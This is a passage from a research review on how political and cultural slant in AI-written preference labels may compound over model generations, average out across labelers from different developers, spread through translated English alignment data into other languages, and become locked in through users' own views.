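| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Weak, then planted | Original model | 40 to 600 pairs | Mostly level |
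| Wang and colleagues | Already present | Unclear | 1,518 articles | Growing, then level |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Already present | Either | 27,752 biographies | Early jump, then uneven |
| Guo and colleagues | Already present | Original model | Up to 50,000 passages | Rare forms keep disappearing |

Restarting from the original model removes a planted trait from the weights, so only the training data can bring it back. The original models in the tests by Roe and colleagues scored below 5 out of 100 for hopelessness, so each restart pulled the trait back toward that low level. If the original model already has the trait, each restart brings it back, and the data can add more. With a moderate penalty, the recursion in the previous section gave the same contrast between neutral and slanted starting models.

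This matters for political opinions because some of models' political slant probably comes from pretraining, as Christian and colleagues' work on reward models suggests. If a developer starts each generation from a new base model, and successive base models learn from similar text, the process may therefore be closer to the setups Wang or Proskurina studied than to Roe's. I would then expect a mild slant to persist or settle at a somewhat higher level, not to grow without limit.

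The few cases in which planted traits grew came mostly from very small samples, so the amount of data helps to explain them. It can't explain the other results, since Guo and colleagues used by far the most data and still saw rare forms disappear. They did find that the changes came sooner when they cut the data to a tenth.

Model size probably matters too, because GPT-2 and the half-billion-parameter Qwen lose coherence easily. But size isn't a full explanation either, since Roe and colleagues found that hopelessness grew under particular settings in both a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

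The count also depends on the team's 15-point threshold for growth. Suppose a model's share of pro-admission answers rose from 60% to 71% over five generations. If its trait score also rose by 11 points, that would not count as growth. The threshold is reasonable for noisy scores, but it could miss the kind of slow political shift that would worry people.

### The test that is missing

None of these experiments had a labeler rank answers to contested questions over several generations. Wang and colleagues measured political leaning but had no labeler. Roe and colleagues used preference training but decided in advance which answers would be preferred. Guo and colleagues had a model score text, but for how well it communicated.

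A direct test could begin with an open model and a set of contested prompts, such as the PRISM questions that Bhatia and colleagues used. The model would write several answers to each prompt and mark the better answer in each pair, following a fixed written constitution. Researchers would train a successor on those marks, and the successor would then label the answers used to train the next generation.

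In every generation, the researchers would classify the positions in the successor's answers and measure their coverage and steerability. They would also have the successor judge a fixed set of pairs, in which two equally good answers take opposite sides, to see whether the labeler's own preference is shifting.

The test would need several comparisons:

- **Restarting and continuing:** one chain returns to the original model each time, and another builds on the previous weights.
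- **A changing and a frozen labeler:** if the slant grows equally fast when the first model labels every generation, the growth comes from repeated selection and not from labelers becoming more slanted.
- **Random marks:** a chain with meaningless labels would show how far stances drift by accident.
- **Human data:** some chains would mix in a fixed share of human preferences on the same questions.

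The samples would have to be fairly large. To tell a 60% share of pro-admission answers from a 65% share, at the usual bar of two standard errors, each model would need to give about

$$n \approx \frac{4\,(0.60\times0.40 + 0.65\times0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 750$$

independent answers. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher. Each chain would also need several repeats, since changing only the random seed was often enough to remove the growth that Roe and colleagues had seen. They evaluated more than 1,000 models in their study, so a small version of the test seems affordable for a university team.

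Researchers could also check for compounding without training any models, by giving the same fixed pairs to successive released models from one company and seeing whether their marks move steadily in one direction. A steady shift would not identify the cause, because companies change much else between releases, as the change between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion shows. But if the marks stayed level across five or six releases, strong compounding in that line of models would be hard to believe.

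## Whether labelers from different developers cancel each other's slant

A developer worried about one labeler's slant can use several labelers. The Olmo 3 models, for example, learned from labelers built by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. If labelers from different companies lean in different directions, mixing them should remove part of the slant. The more of their slant the labelers share, the less mixing them should remove.

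### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose five labelers each judge many pairs in which one answer argues for higher admissions and an equally good one argues for lower. A labeler with no tilt would favour each side half the time. Part of each labeler's tilt is common to all five, perhaps because they were trained on much the same web text, and the rest comes from its own developer's choices.

| Labeler | Common tilt (points) | Private tilt (points) | Marks for higher admissions |
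|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +9 | 69% |
| B | +10 | −6 | 54% |
| C | +10 | +4 | 64% |
| D | +10 | −8 | 52% |
| E | +10 | +3 | 63% |
| Average | +10 | +0.4 | 60.4% |

The private tilts nearly cancel, and the common tilt survives in full. This panel was a little lucky. If private tilts are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n of them is typically about σ/√n away from zero. Here σ is about 6.4 points, so five labelers would usually leave about 2.9 points and twenty would leave 1.4. With a common tilt of s, the panel's typical distance from an even split is

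$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

The error is 11.9 points with one labeler and 10.4 with five, and it never falls below 10 however many are added. If the labelers did not share a tilt, going from one to five would have cut the error by more than half.

The way the developer combines the marks can increase the slant. If the developer keeps every mark, the dataset favours higher admissions 60.4% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of the five labelers raises this to 69%, which matches the most slanted labeler alone. If each labeler always marks its more probable choice, all five choose the pro-admission answer on every pair. Anyone inspecting the data would then see models from five companies agree completely, and might mistake this for evidence that the pro-admission answer was better.

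Tilts can also point in different directions on different questions. If the tilts of any two labelers have a correlation of ρ across questions, then n labelers are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the comparison of 21 judges by Cao and colleagues, the weights that two judges gave to attributes such as clarity had an average correlation of 0.61. Those weights mostly concern ordinary quality, so they are only a rough guide to politics. But if tilts on contested questions were as strongly correlated, five labelers would be worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth about 1.6.

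### Similar wording and similar ideas

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models resemble one another. The researchers had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, 50 times each. Like Karouzos and colleagues, they scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 and sometimes used the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

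Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity if the models share training data or alignment methods. They suggest that shared data sources or contamination by model-written text may make models similar, but they did not test either explanation.

Most of the requests asked for creative writing, so the study concerns wording and ideas, not positions on contested questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, also dispute how much it shows about ideas. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, and Jiang and colleagues caution that the baseline isn't matched.

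Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The share Jiang and colleagues had reported above 0.8 was 61%, still two to three times as high.

That gap is weaker evidence about a mixed panel than it appears, because the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model. The lowest average for different models is 0.71, about the level Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. So the scores alone can't show that developers' models share ideas.

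Counting the ideas directly gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled the original answers from 43 models to a request for a metaphor involving time, and 90% used the river. But the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may have been copying people faithfully. Neither team has human answers that could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected models had written most of them.

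### One word from each of 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each and counted exact matches instead of using similarity scores. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. In an older American study of how people name members of categories, 31% of participants said "oak" first.

Across the 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. Parikh also counted one vote per model in 14 of these categories. The models' votes were as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. The comparison is imperfect because the human participants were American undergraduates in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

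His results on second choices matter most for averaging. Models that avoided the usual answer mostly agreed on the alternative, so their departures from the common choice were not independent either. For example, "broccoli" made up 83% of the vegetable answers that weren't "carrot". Models from the same family did share some rare answers. Of the 93 models with relatives in the census, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with about 43 expected from their general habits. Families therefore have some slant of their own, but it is small next to the slant they have in common.

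Some of the shared tilt exists before any labeler is involved. Parikh had the released base versions of open models rank the panel's most popular answers, and they put the top one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning then brought the models' own answers much closer to the panel's. Switching to another company's labeler would probably leave much of a tilt like this in place.

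A preference for oaks is not a moral view, and the prompt closest to ethics, "Name a virtue", produced some of the most varied answers in the census, with "honesty" the most common at only 23%. But Parikh cites the AI values dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, as showing that models give nearly identical rankings when forced to choose between options. A labeler that ranks answers also faces a forced choice, so that result may be more relevant than the census.

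### Moral and political positions

Models from different developers seem to share moral reasons. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave reasons that overlapped much more than people's did, so using all three as labelers would add little variety of reasons.

Jiang and colleagues found another problem that several labelers may share. They collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and judge models. The match was much worse for the answers on which people disagreed most. (Some of that drop may be statistical, since answers that divide people tend to have similar average ratings, which leaves less to correlate.)

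One model playing many people doesn't seem to be a good substitute for a varied panel. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, compared seven models' simulated answers with the views of 277 professional philosophers. They conclude that the simulations systematically reduced philosophical disagreement, and that current models may be unsuitable for eliciting values when the diversity of views must be represented faithfully. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to contested philosophical positions, but it measures whether each model can reproduce a varied group, and all seven could fail at that in different ways.

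Mixing developers increases diversity in some settings. In the tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, eight models together covered far more viewpoints than the average model did alone. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that generate ideas together. Replacing a single model with a mix of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 raised the diversity of ideas by 34% and 15% in groups where some agents had more authority than others, but lowered it by 4% in groups of equals. Labelers usually work separately, with no leader to defer to, so the larger gains may not carry over to them.

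On some political questions, models take opposite sides, as DeepSeek and most of the other models did on China, and Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 did on abortion. (Even on abstract ethics there are reports of disagreement. A commenter on *llms views on philosophy 2026* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled GPT-5 defending the view that moral claims can be objectively true against Claude Opus 4.1, which eventually conceded.)

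Opposite slants cancel only if they are about equally strong and the developer gives them about equal weight. On Tibet, a majority vote of the nine models that Alali and colleagues tested would discard DeepSeek's position. Keeping every model's label would preserve it as a minority view, but the mix of views would still depend on which companies' models the developer chose, not on how opinion is divided in any population.

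Disagreement between labelers is useful even when it doesn't cancel a slant. The research on text labeling described earlier found that models disagree more with one another on texts that divide people. A developer could therefore treat disagreement between labelers as a sign that a question is contested, and keep the differing labels in the training data. But this check fails when the labelers share a slant, because their agreement makes a contested question look as if it has one right answer.

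### Feedback that drives models apart

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested whether two copies of the same model could diverge by learning from politically different users. One copy learned from simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse mix.

The training used the 500 OpinionQA survey questions on which the parties differed most. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and 50 simulated users each chose a favourite and a least favourite. Simulated Democrats preferred the answer that real Democrats had supported most, and simulated Republicans preferred the one that real Republicans had supported most. After training the copies on these pairs with direct preference optimization, the team gave both of them 160 new questions with large partisan gaps. The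 table shows how often the copies chose different answers, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 1.5 billion | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 20 billion | 20.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 7 billion | 12.1% |

In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. For Qwen, the effect carried over to subjects that the team had left out of training, and the copies differed on 39.8% of the questions about those subjects. For Mistral, the expected political pattern carried over mainly to economic policy, and for GPT-OSS its direction varied by subject and prompt format.

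Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90–10 audiences as a stress test, not an estimate of how users divide today. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training. With half as many passes through the data and a third of the learning rate, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The team didn't train two copies on the same audience, so some of the differences may be random, although chance wouldn't explain their consistent direction. The simulated users didn't reflect any disagreement within each party, the questions were multiple choice, and commercial training works differently.

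The study included no AI labelers, but a labeler with a strong political lean could have the same effect as a one-sided audience. If two companies each relied on their own slanted model for labels, the models they trained could diverge in a similar way.

Mixing the feedback largely prevented the copies from diverging. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, with one run per condition, the two copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. This is consistent with averaging, since mixed feedback gave both copies the same target, but it doesn't show that the target was free of slant.

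### Variety within a model and across a market

A market can offer several opinions even if every model in it has only one. Entropy separates the two kinds of variety. If people use several models equally often, then

$$H(\text{all answers together}) = \text{average } H(\text{each model}) + \text{variety between models}$$

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models. Here are three invented markets, each with two models that answer the immigration question:

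| Market | Within each model (bits) | Between models (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both argue for each side half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One always argues for more immigration, the other for less | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both always argue for more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two markets contain the same total variety, but someone who uses a single model will hear both sides only in the first. Many people may stick to one model. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

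The feedback experiment measured only variety between models. The team recorded one answer per question from each copy, so a copy's own answers could have become less varied while the two copies moved apart. The simulated users always rewarded their party's most popular answer, which would encourage this. Tuning commonly reduces the variety of default answers within a model, and a wider choice of companies doesn't reverse that loss.

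Sharing labelers can reduce the slant in a company's labels, but it also makes different companies' labels more alike. Suppose labelers A to E belong to five companies, and each company uses only its own. The pro-admission share of the labels then ranges from 52% to 69%. If all five companies use the full panel, every dataset has a share of 60.4%. Companies A, C and E get less slanted labels, B and D get more slanted ones, and the differences between the companies' labels disappear. The differences would also disappear if all five bought their labels from one popular model, but every dataset would then have that model's slant.

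## What translated English alignment data does to other languages

Even a panel of labelers from five companies would probably label mostly English data. To build an assistant that answers well in Japanese or Urdu, developers often machine-translate an English dataset that a model wrote and ranked. The labeler's choices about an English prompt then shape answers to people who might never have put the question that way.

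Opinions can also spread from one language to another without any translated text, because a model uses the same parameters to answer in every language. Training on English answers may therefore shift a model's Japanese answers toward the English ones, even if the developer discards the translated data.

### A care-home question on its way into Japanese

Suppose an English dataset contains the prompt "My mother is 82 and can't live alone any more. Should I move her into a care home?" The table shows this invented example at each stage of the pipeline.

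| Step | What the Japanese dataset takes from English | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One adult child decides about one parent | Whether a wife should give up her job to look after her husband's mother |
| Model-written answer | Your own health and career matter too, so ask your mother what she wants | An answer that starts from what children owe their parents |
| Ranking | The clearer, more supportive answer wins | How Japanese readers would split over the advice itself |
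| Translation | Direct advice in an evenly polite tone | Very deferential or very familiar ways of giving it |

Japanese families disagree about care homes too, but the translated dataset contains an English-speaking version of the disagreement.

Prompts translated from English cover only topics that someone first raised in English. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million examples used to train the open chat model Zephyr, was 99.9% English.

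Collecting text from native speakers doesn't automatically fill the gap. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) filtered Aya, a large collection of questions and answers that people wrote in their own languages, for culturally specific examples. They kept 27% of the Chinese examples, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic. To cover everyday norms, they recruited international students, who searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" for ideas. People rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted, so the question about the husband's mother may be scarce even in text by Japanese writers.

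The model-written answers narrow the choice further. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a five-country study of people's preferences on two scales, traditional against secular values and survival against self-expression. Traditional values stress religion, family and authority, and survival values stress physical and economic security. In every country, a substantial share of participants fell into each of the four combinations. But when the researchers sampled model answers in the ordinary way, they covered traditional values only 15% of the time and survival values 30%. A sampling method designed to make the candidate answers differ raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

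If none of the candidate answers starts from what children owe their parents, neither a model nor a panel of Japanese raters can choose one that does.

Rankings of answers probably pass on fewer values than the answers themselves do. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) analyses the reasons PRISM participants gave for preferring one answer to another. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, although all the conversations were about values or controversies. Participants mostly rewarded general quality. This fits the small value gaps that Bhatia and colleagues found in ordinary preference data. However, people don't always know or state why they like an answer.

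A labeler may also favour translated text. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to human and machine translations of the same sentence. Most of the models usually assigned a higher probability to the machine translation, even when its wording was obviously unnatural. Ranking whole answers in Japanese is a different task, but a labeler with the same preference would tend to give lower ranks to the answers that sound most local.

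### What happens to tone

An English answer might advise, "Be honest with your mother and set clear limits." Even a word-for-word accurate translation can sound brusque in Japanese, where speakers adjust their verbs and forms of address to the listener's rank and closeness.

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes the same problem in office e-mail. If someone asks whether a report will be ready by five, an American might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might express doubt by saying it is possible. A literal translation turns that doubt into a yes. The team had GPT-4.5 translate five American e-mails into Japanese, with and without guidance about the reader's culture, and 50 native speakers rated the tone. The team concluded that culturally tailored prompts can improve how well the translation fits the reader's culture. A developer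 could give such guidance when translating a training set, although the conventions for advice about a parent differ from those for a request to a boss.

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, measured how much tone survives translation. They trained a separate scorer for each language on text that native speakers had rated, for example from 0 (rude) to 1 (polite). They then translated texts X with a system T and correlated the scores before and after:

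$$A = r\big(C_1(X),\, C_2(T(X))\big)$$

C₁ and C₂ are the scorers for the original language and the new one. A value of 1 would mean that translation kept the messages in the same order from politest to rudest. Google Translate did best, with an average of 0.58 across politeness, intimacy and formality. Results were worst for translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

The translations also clustered around a neutral tone. The table gives the standard deviation of politeness scores for messages between Wikipedia editors.

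| Language | Written by native speakers | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The Japanese spread fell by more than half. English-speaking editors may have varied less to begin with, so translation might not explain the whole difference.

Ordinary quality checks miss this flattening of tone. Two popular automatic translation scores agreed closely with each other but had no reliable positive relationship with the style measure. A developer who keeps only the best-scoring translations would therefore keep the flattened tone. Havaldar and colleagues raised the politeness score from 0.53 to 0.70 by giving the translator five native examples in a matching tone. But this method needs native text with ratings, which a language that depends on translation is likely to lack.

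Some of the loss may happen before alignment begins. Vanmassenhove (2025) notes in *Losing our Tail, Again* that much of the web text in many languages is already machine-translated, so a new base model learns from it in pre-training. She also describes earlier experiments in which translation systems translated the English "president" as the masculine *président* far more often than as the feminine *présidente*. After repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared, much as rare verb forms did in the ten-generation experiment with LLaMA-2.

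### English training that changes other languages

Ryan and colleagues gave an early picture of what English-centred alignment does to a model's opinions. They compared two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with four chat models that developers had built from them. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how much closer each model M was to Americans than to the people of country c:

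$$\text{gap}_c = \big[1 - JS(M, \text{US})\big] - \big[1 - JS(M, c)\big]$$

The gap is how much further a model's answers are from those of a country's people than from those of Americans. Distance is measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of answers. For Jordan, the gap was 0.3% for Llama 2 and 4.5% for its chat version. The gap for China rose less, from 1.4% to 3.1%. Llama 2 was closer to Nigerians than to Americans, with a gap of −2.5%, but the chat version was closer to Americans, with a gap of 3.5%. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

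These figures describe Llama 2 Chat, the only one of the four chat models whose preference labels came from people. The other three were trained on GPT-4's labels and showed similar trends. An English-centred process seems to pull models toward American opinion whether people or models do the labeling.

However, one of the chat models, Starling, ranked countries much as its base model did. It was trained on the scores of a reward model that had learned from GPT-4's labels and ranked countries almost as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that the tuning prompts don't cover.

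Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested transfer between languages directly in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They asked 15 instruction-tuned models, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. They varied the wording and sampled 30 replies to each version. Only six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, gave stable enough answers for further analysis.

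The overall left–right stance of these six models did not differ significantly between English and any of the other four languages. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Answers varied much more between models than between languages. The models did not reproduce the considerable variation in average political views found in surveys across European countries.

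A model might give similar political answers in five languages by coincidence, or because its developer had tuned each language the same way. To rule out these explanations, the team changed a model's politics in English only and checked its answers in the other languages. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos and showed each with both orders of the answer options, for 20,000 training examples. In the left-leaning version of the data, the preferred reply agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones, and the right-leaning version reversed these preferences. The team then trained Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on each version with direct preference optimization.

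The answers shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. After training, Phi's answers did not differ significantly between languages, and Llama's did so on only one issue, the welfare state, after right-leaning training. The right-leaning data had the larger effect because the models had started on the left. The team also asked the models to write short opinionated texts instead of saying whether they agreed with statements. Models trained on left-leaning data wrote the most left-leaning texts, and models trained on right-leaning data wrote the least left-leaning ones, though nearly all the texts still leaned left.

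These labels were completely one-sided, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far a labeler's mild slant would spread. It does show that a political lean can reach another language without translated data. Together with the Starling result, it suggests that a lean may spread more easily across languages than across topics, although the evidence comes from different models and questions.

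### Correcting one language without moving the rest

This transfer matters for a developer who wants to treat languages separately. Suppose a model recommends a care home in half of its answers in both English and Japanese, and English training raises the English share to 80%, a change of ln 4, or 1.39, in log-odds. If 90% of that change carries over, the Japanese share rises to 78% although the developer has added no Japanese data.

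The developer now trains on Japanese preferences until the Japanese share is back at 50%. If transfer is just as strong in the other direction, the English share falls to 57%. The two languages end up seven points apart instead of the 30 the developer wanted. This reverse transfer is an assumption, because Weeber and colleagues trained only on English data. But they too conclude that building alignment data for one language in isolation is not enough.

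Transfer might be weaker between less closely related languages. Weeber and colleagues tested five Western languages with plenty of training text, and they say Chinese or Arabic might give different results. But they expect a language with little training text to behave much like English. They also cite a 2024 study in which Choenni and colleagues tuned models in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian and found that cultural differences between twelve test languages partly survived. Those differences could have survived because of the languages used, or because the study measured cultural values and not party politics.

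The subject matter could also explain why translation often changed models' stances in the tests by Alali and colleagues. Many of their questions concerned conflicts between countries, where text in each language may favour the country that speaks it. Weeber and colleagues mostly used questions about domestic issues such as taxes and welfare. A model may therefore change sides on a border dispute when the language changes, but give much the same answers about the role of the state. Advice about an aging parent doesn't involve a conflict between countries, so it seems closer to the domestic questions, but nobody has tested this.

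### Speaking a language and sharing its speakers' values

A model that becomes fluent in Danish won't necessarily become more Danish in outlook if English opinions come along with language skills. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* with three Google Gemma models and three OpenAI models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, such as abortion, and to write down the replies. They then compared the share of these invented people who were in favour with the results of large international values surveys.

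The prompts never mentioned a country, so only their language indicated whose opinions the model should simulate. For Gemma, better language ability went with a closer match to real opinion in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this relationship was clear only in English, and in Dutch the match became significantly worse as ability rose.

Rystrøm and colleagues expected that English-based alignment, if it dominated, would make answers in the smaller languages resemble American opinion. The Dutch results fit this, since five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion when answering in Dutch. Three models matched American opinion better than Danish opinion when answering in Danish. No model showed this pattern in Portuguese, contrary to the expectation.

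Much of the variation was noise. A model's consistency when asked again was a better predictor of its match with real people than its language ability was. Even the best matches had a correlation of only about 0.4. GPT-3.5 also translated the prompts and classified the replies, so its tendencies may have affected every result.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that nearly all of the 26 models it tested matched local values less well in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English. The average loss was small, at 0.050 on the paper's alignment score, and the models' weaker skills in those languages could explain it.

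Models' cultural knowledge varies more with the language of the prompt than their moral views do. In *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set in particular cultures, accuracy was about eight points lower when the researchers translated the original prompts into English. The models in the CARE study also did better on cultural questions in the local language. Someone who asks in Japanese about care homes may therefore get better information about the Japanese system, but much the same view of who in the family should decide.

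### Native preferences against translated ones

CARE comes closest to a direct comparison of translated and native alignment data. It contains 3,490 culturally specific questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with about 31,700 answers that native speakers ranked and rated from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The questions cover local foods and places, sayings, everyday common sense, social norms and subjective opinions about cultural matters.

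The team trained four open models with direct preference optimization on CARE and, separately, on general datasets. Two of the general datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, consisted of model-written English data that had been translated. Another, HelpSteer3, was not translated from English, and people had ranked its answers. GPT-4o scored the models' answers out of 10 against reference answers written by people, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings. The table gives the average change across the four models, calculated from the published scores.

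| Training data | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE (native, cultural) | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| UltraFeedback (translated, general) | +0.34 | +0.08 | not tested |
| OpenOrca (translated, general) | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| HelpSteer3 (native, general) | not tested | −0.25 | −0.04 |

CARE did best in all three languages, with only 644 training questions in Arabic against about 2,000 pairs for each translated set. The obvious reading is that native preferences beat translated ones. But HelpSteer3 was native as well, and in Chinese it did worse than either translated set. CARE may have won mainly because its questions were about the cultures in the test. (HelpSteer3 had only about 200 Japanese pairs, so that figure means little.)

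A related experiment supports this reading. The team trained Llama 3.1 on the same number of native speakers' preference rankings each time but changed which cultures the questions covered. Training only on questions about foreign cultures lowered the model's scores on the local culture, and a mixture of local and foreign questions worked best.

The effect of alignment data is also limited. Further pretraining on Japanese text raised three models' Japanese scores by one to three points, and training on CARE afterwards added no more than about 0.4 points. CARE hardly helped models that knew little about a culture to begin with. Preference labels only mark which of a model's answers is better, so they can't teach it a custom it has never read about.

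None of this measures opinions on contested questions. A model's answers about care homes might be culturally appropriate, with the right honorifics and a correct description of the Japanese insurance system, and still always recommend the same choice. A model could score higher on CARE while expressing a narrower range of positions, especially because the team trained only on the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question.

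A proper test would hold the topics fixed. Researchers could take a few hundred disputed family and political questions in Japanese and build two datasets from them, one with translated English answers and a labeler's rankings, the other with answers and rankings by Japanese people. They would train a copy of the same model on each dataset, then classify the positions in each copy's Japanese and English answers. Another pair of datasets would use questions that Japanese people had raised themselves. No one seems to have run this experiment yet.

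### The case for translating anyway

For many languages, the realistic alternative to translated alignment data is almost no alignment data. Tülu, another chat model that Ryan and colleagues studied, was trained on more than a million examples, of which 71 were in Bengali. UltraChat had no Bengali. All four chat models became worse at answering questions in Bengali after alignment.

Leaving a language out of alignment data can harm a model's usefulness as well as its opinions. Zephyr, which was trained almost entirely on English, became significantly worse at answering questions in six of nine languages. Tülu improved in most of them, which Ryan and colleagues credit to the 13% of its data that was accidentally in other languages. Someone who needs help understanding a benefits letter in Bengali would be better off with slightly American advice than with an assistant that misreads the letter.

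Translation also helped in one respect in the CARE results, where translated UltraFeedback improved all four models in Arabic. *IKS-Instruct* (2026), a paper about Indian-language data, cites earlier work that found English example answers transfer well to other languages, though native ones do better. Translated data seems a reasonable way to teach a model to follow instructions, keep to the point and avoid errors.

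Readers may not notice that the advice is foreign, or may not mind. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) describes a survey in which people read story summaries in their own language and chose between possible morals. They consistently preferred model-written morals to human-written ones, and their choices depended most on whether a moral suited the particular story. This supports the case for translation, but it also means that user complaints are an unreliable way to discover that a local view has been lost.

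Having native speakers edit translations is cheaper than writing everything afresh. *Pak3H* (2026), an Urdu test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, replaced foreign references with Pakistani ones and had people correct the machine translation. Models scored 50.6% on the edited truthfulness questions and 47.8% on the raw translations, a modest gap. Editing also wouldn't add questions that the English original lacks, such as the one about the husband's mother in a prompt about care homes.

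A developer could translate most of the data, where a good answer is much the same everywhere, and pay native speakers to write and rank material on family, religion and politics. CARE improved Arabic answers with fewer than 700 questions, which suggests that the native-written set could be small. But if opinions transfer between other languages as they did between the five Western ones, a small Japanese set would have to counteract a much larger English one, and it is unknown how much native data that would take.

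## How a slant could become permanent through the people who use the models

Paying Japanese people to write and rank answers about care homes corrects a slant only if those people did not get their views on care homes from a chatbot. Most of the limits on compounding described so far depend on the same condition, because they work only if models haven't influenced the human data.

In the equations of Zhao and colleagues, a loop with half human data stopped at 64% pro-admission answers because the public stayed at 60–40. If people's views instead shifted a tenth of the way toward the model's mix in every generation, the model's share would pass 80% after about 50 generations and keep rising. The model would differ from a fresh opinion poll along the way by only three or four points, because the public would have moved too.

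Models already write some of the text that would count as fresh human data. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference that forbids AI-generated reviews. Detection software classified 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews as model-written. Those reviews gave scores about a point higher than human ones and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. A developer who collected them as examples of expert judgement would be collecting a model's judgement attributed to a person.

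Models can also change people's judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed.

### The lock-in hypothesis

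Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this circulation of beliefs can end in *lock-in*, where a view is so entrenched that later evidence or argument no longer shifts it. In their mathematical model, lock-in requires a feedback loop and too much trust.

In the model, a group of people and one AI system estimate the same unknown number, such as the effect of immigration on wages. In each round, each of them takes a noisy measurement. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its measurements with everyone's estimates. Every estimate comes with a precision, which works like a count of the measurements behind it. People treat the AI's precision as independent evidence, although part of it came from them, so they count their own measurements again in every round.

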